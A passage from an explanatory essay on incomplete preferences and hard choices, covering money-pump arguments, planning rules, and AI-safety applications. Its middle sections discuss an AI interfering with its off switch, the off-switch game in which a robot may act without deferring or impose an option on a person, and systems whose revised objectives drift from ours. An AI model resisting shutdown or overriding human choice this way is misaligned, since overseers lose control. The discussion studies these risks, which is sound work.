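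The shortest-answer rule would make both replacements every time, and an agent that picks at random would sometimes make them. Someone could then charge the agent a small fee to exchange A for A+, which it prefers, and repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this series of trades a money pump.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses cases like this to argue that rationality requires the axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness. But incomplete preferences alone don't force the agent into the loss. Petersen distinguishes pumps that force an agent to lose from pumps that only allow it to. Agents with incomplete but transitive preferences are safe from the first kind even if they never look ahead. The leaflet is an example of the second kind.

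According to *There are no coherence theorems*, the theorems that people cite against incomplete preferences, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, state which axioms are equivalent to maximising expected utility. None of them states that an agent who violates the axioms will choose a strategy worse than another available one.

The simplest protection is to keep the default unless another text is better. An assistant that follows this rule never swaps A+ for B. The other replies allow this first swap but prevent the second.

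### Memory and planning

An agent with a memory can refuse any option that is worse than one it has already given up. After replacing A+ with B, the assistant would reject A. If it had started with B and never held A+, it could accept A. Its choice between A and B depends on its history, so no fixed ranking of the two texts describes all its behaviour. If the assistant keeps no memory between sessions, the developer would have to store the discarded drafts for it to follow this rule across sessions.

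An agent can also plan. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the agent in a standard money pump treats every choice as its last, even though it could look at the whole sequence first. *Money-Pump Arguments* lists this among the influential objections, along with the reply that a resolute agent can make a plan and stick to it.

Petersen develops the planning reply into a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. In the leaflet example, it works as follows:

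1. Before the first swap, the agent lists the possible final texts: A+ if it never swaps, B if it swaps once, and A if it swaps twice.
2. It rules out the plan that ends with A, because the plan that keeps A+ is better.
3. It picks either remaining plan.
4. If it has moved to B and now faces A, it considers both but keeps B, because it ruled out the plan leading to A earlier.

Step 4 never makes the agent choose against its preferences, because it applies only when they don't settle the choice. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with something worse than another plan would have given it. When there are chance events, the result holds for an agent that simply re-plans at each step if the probabilities of those events don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. For an agent that also predicts its own later choices, the result holds without that condition.

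### Whether the planner's ranking becomes complete

The debate matters for AI safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down. An agent with no preference about when it is shut down has less reason to interfere with the off switch. If good planning made the agent's preferences complete, the proposal might fail.

In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, John Wentworth objects that the agent in effect chooses a complete ranking when it picks a plan at the start, and then follows that ranking. Petersen replies that the choice doesn't reveal a complete ranking. If the agent picks B from A, A+ and B, it might still pick A+ when offered the same three again. Petersen likens the agent to a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where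 it will end up, but that doesn't show it preferred hay.

Unforeseen options narrow the agent's choices. If it gave up A+ for B without expecting to meet A, and refuses anything worse than what it gave up, it has to keep B. Petersen proves that this narrowing is limited when the options divide into groups, with every option comparable to the others in its group and to none outside it. The agent can then still choose arbitrarily among at least one option from each group. For A, A+, B and B+ = (3, 8.5), there are two groups, and the agent can still choose either A+ or B+. But the options can't be divided this way if one possible answer is better than both A and B, since that answer would belong to both groups. The limit therefore doesn't cover many rankings based on a range of weights.

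Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with an incomplete ranking would want to complete it. In their example, two people share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, and David ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. John blocks a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

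They could agree in advance that John will accept the first swap and David the second. If one kind of offer is more common, they can accept that kind only some of the time, so they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only overall change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. This is the same pattern as in the small-improvement test, with mushroom as A, pepperoni as A+ and anchovy as B.

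The same reasoning counts against choosing by coin flip in a deployed system. Suppose half of the requests allow only A or B, and the other half only A+ or B.

| Policy | A | B | A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin each time | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| B on the first kind of request, A+ on the second | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The second policy replaces every A with an A+ and leaves the share of B unchanged, so its average score is higher at every admissible weight. A fixed weight between 0.476 and 0.5 would produce the same policy. More generally, if a developer judges policies by their average scores and allows random mixtures of them, any undominated policy is best under at least one admissible weight, as in the earlier result on when maximality and E-admissibility coincide.

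Wentworth is therefore right about a single plan that covers every request, since one complete ranking can reproduce its choices, apart from ties. But Petersen is right that the preferences didn't determine which ranking. Another copy of the agent could have picked a plan that matches a different one.

Whether a developer should plan across all requests is a separate question. The second policy changes individual answers only from A to B or from B to A+. Each change replaces an answer with an incomparable one, so no user gets a better answer than the coin would have given. Hare's opaque-sweetening puzzle has the same structure. The reason to drop the coin is strong for someone who evaluates the policy as a whole, but much weaker for someone who thinks each user should receive a justifiable answer.

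Wentworth and Lorell list other weaknesses in their argument. The two people must expect the same offers, and they plan ahead when making the agreement but ignore the future when trading. The argument also treats a lack of preference as a refusal to swap, whereas Petersen's agent may either swap or refuse.

### When a machine should ask

Handing the choice to a person leaves the ranking incomplete, but the machine needs a reason to hand it over. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in the off-switch game, in which a robot can carry out an action, do nothing, or let a human decide whether to allow the action. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reformulates the game so that the human first sends information to the robot. In the version that Benavoli and colleagues analyse, she sends her preferences, and the robot learns from them what she values.

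A simplified example shows how uncertainty can make it better for the robot to let the human decide. Doing nothing is worth 0, and the human makes the right decision 90% of the time. If the robot is certain that its action is worth 1, letting her decide yields only 0.9 on average, so it acts without asking. Now suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 3 and a 40% chance of being worth −2, and the human knows which. Acting still yields 1 on average, but letting her decide yields 1.54, because she usually stops the bad action.

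Forcing a rational person to choose between incomparable options makes her look error-prone, as the earlier analysis of random weights showed. A robot with no uncertainty about her values then never defers to her. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this by letting her answer "incomparable" and giving the robot a vector of payoffs. If she is rational, deferring to her is then never dominated by acting or by doing nothing.

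This guarantee allows the robot to defer but does not require it to. Suppose B is the default, the robot proposes A+, and the human, who finds the two incomparable, would keep B. Deferring gives her B and acting gives her A+, so neither dominates the other, and the payoffs alone allow the robot to impose A+ without asking. Benavoli and colleagues protect the human's choice by adding a rule that the robot takes no action when it is undecided.

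Asking can also carry a penalty. A robot that is certain of the human's values then never asks, even if the human is perfectly rational. An uncertain robot asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty, which in the example must be below 0.54. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value their supervisory role shouldn't penalise the robot for asking.

### The Parity Model

Ruth Chang leads a project at Oxford with the roboticist Nick Hawes to build systems that recognise when options are on a par and flag them for people. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, a UK government-backed grant for AI safety funds the work. In recruitment, for example, a system would rank most candidates itself but refer a hard choice to the hiring committee. The committee would then clarify which values matter most, and its answer would affect both the decision and the algorithm's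 later behaviour.

The team is also prototyping an app in which a language model helps people with personal decisions. The app identifies whether a choice is hard, goes through the values at stake, and asks what the user is willing to commit to. The one-year project uses simplified models, and the faculty reports no test results. A related project for senior military commanders, led by Bryce Goodman, is at an early stage.

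Commitment is central to Chang's account. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, she says that committing to being a philosopher rather than a lawyer gives someone a new reason to be one. She thinks machines can't do this for us. A machine that settles our hard choices is like well-meaning parents who pick our career. The career may be no worse than the alternatives, but we lose the chance to decide who we become. This partly answers *The Specification Trap*, because the person's answer creates a ranking instead of serving as evidence of one that already existed.

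How the system records a commitment affects how it handles later pairs. Suppose a committee facing two candidates with the scores of A and B chooses A. If the system treats this as a one-off, it will flag the next such pair too. If it treats the choice as a lasting constraint on the weights, the admissible range shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.6, and the system now ranks A+ above B without asking anyone. If another committee later chooses B over A, only a weight of 0.5 remains, and the system ranks everything on the basis of two opposite choices, either of which may have been arbitrary.

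### Who resolves the choice

Wang doubts that handing choices to people is a general solution. A self-driving car may face many hard choices on one journey, and giving them all to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. The same is probably true of algorithmic trading and some medical and military systems. If people settled the trade-offs in advance, the car would then apply a complete ranking on the road. Wang also notes that we have long used ordinary software that can't identify hard choices, so Chang needs to explain why AI systems must. Part of Wang's own answer is that AI systems tend to be more general and less closely supervised.

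Even a system that identifies hard choices faces what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. An agent resolves a hard choice by forming a preference through deliberation, without learning new facts. Flipping a coin, applying fixed weights or dropping all but one member of a unanimity ensemble selects an option without forming a preference in this way. When Sartre's student deliberates and decides to fight, he changes what he cares about. Wang argues that no known technology lets AI systems revise their objectives like this, since even systems that modify their own rewards do so within a framework that people designed for human purposes. Wang bases this claim on expert opinion and doesn't try to prove it.

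The remaining options are to ask a person, pick arbitrarily, or build systems that can resolve hard choices themselves. Wang sees a case for building such systems only where the other two options are unsuitable. Accountability may be a reason not to pick arbitrarily, because a coin flip breaks the connection between an agent's internal state and its actions. But most philosophers doubt that AI systems can be accountable, and a system that revises its own objectives might drift from ours and become harder to interpret. People may also want to make some value trade-offs themselves. Wang reaches no overall verdict. The accountability argument looks weak for now, since a company can answer for its decision to use a coin flip just as it can for its choice of weights.

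### Looking for a better option

Sometimes nobody has to choose between A and B. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. They seem to be in conflict until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. The option "divide the orange" covered several actions, and one of them, giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker, suits both.

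They call this value refinement. An agent splits a broadly described option into more specific versions and evaluates each one. Suppose A is a plan to write a direct, useful answer rather than a finished text. A quarter of the ways to carry it out include clear warning signs and score (8, 9), and the rest score (8, 1). The average is (8, 3), as before, but a version with warning signs is better than B on both dimensions, so the system can choose it without any weights.

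London and Mohseni prove that refining options into more specific versions has a positive probability of revealing one that is at least as good as all the others on every dimension and better on at least one. The main condition, which they consider mild, is that the agent's beliefs allow for such a discovery. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the probability is large. For an agent with a single utility function, they also prove that free refinement raises the expected value of its best option if the agent expects its current valuations to be right on average and the more specific versions might differ in value. If each refinement has a cost and the gains diminish, the agent should stop when the next expected gain falls below the cost.

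For a language model, refinement mostly means writing more drafts. A draft like A+ doesn't help, because it is still incomparable with B. But with a range of admissible weights, a draft can beat B without being better on every dimension, as the earlier answer with scores (10, 3.5) does.

Unlike fixed weights, refinement leaves A and B unranked. If the better draft later becomes unavailable, the system faces the same hard choice as before. Refinement can also make the choice harder. For example, Sartre's student might discover a resistance group near his mother's home. If joining it would do less for France than joining the Free French, and less for his mother than staying with her, he could have three incomparable options instead of two.
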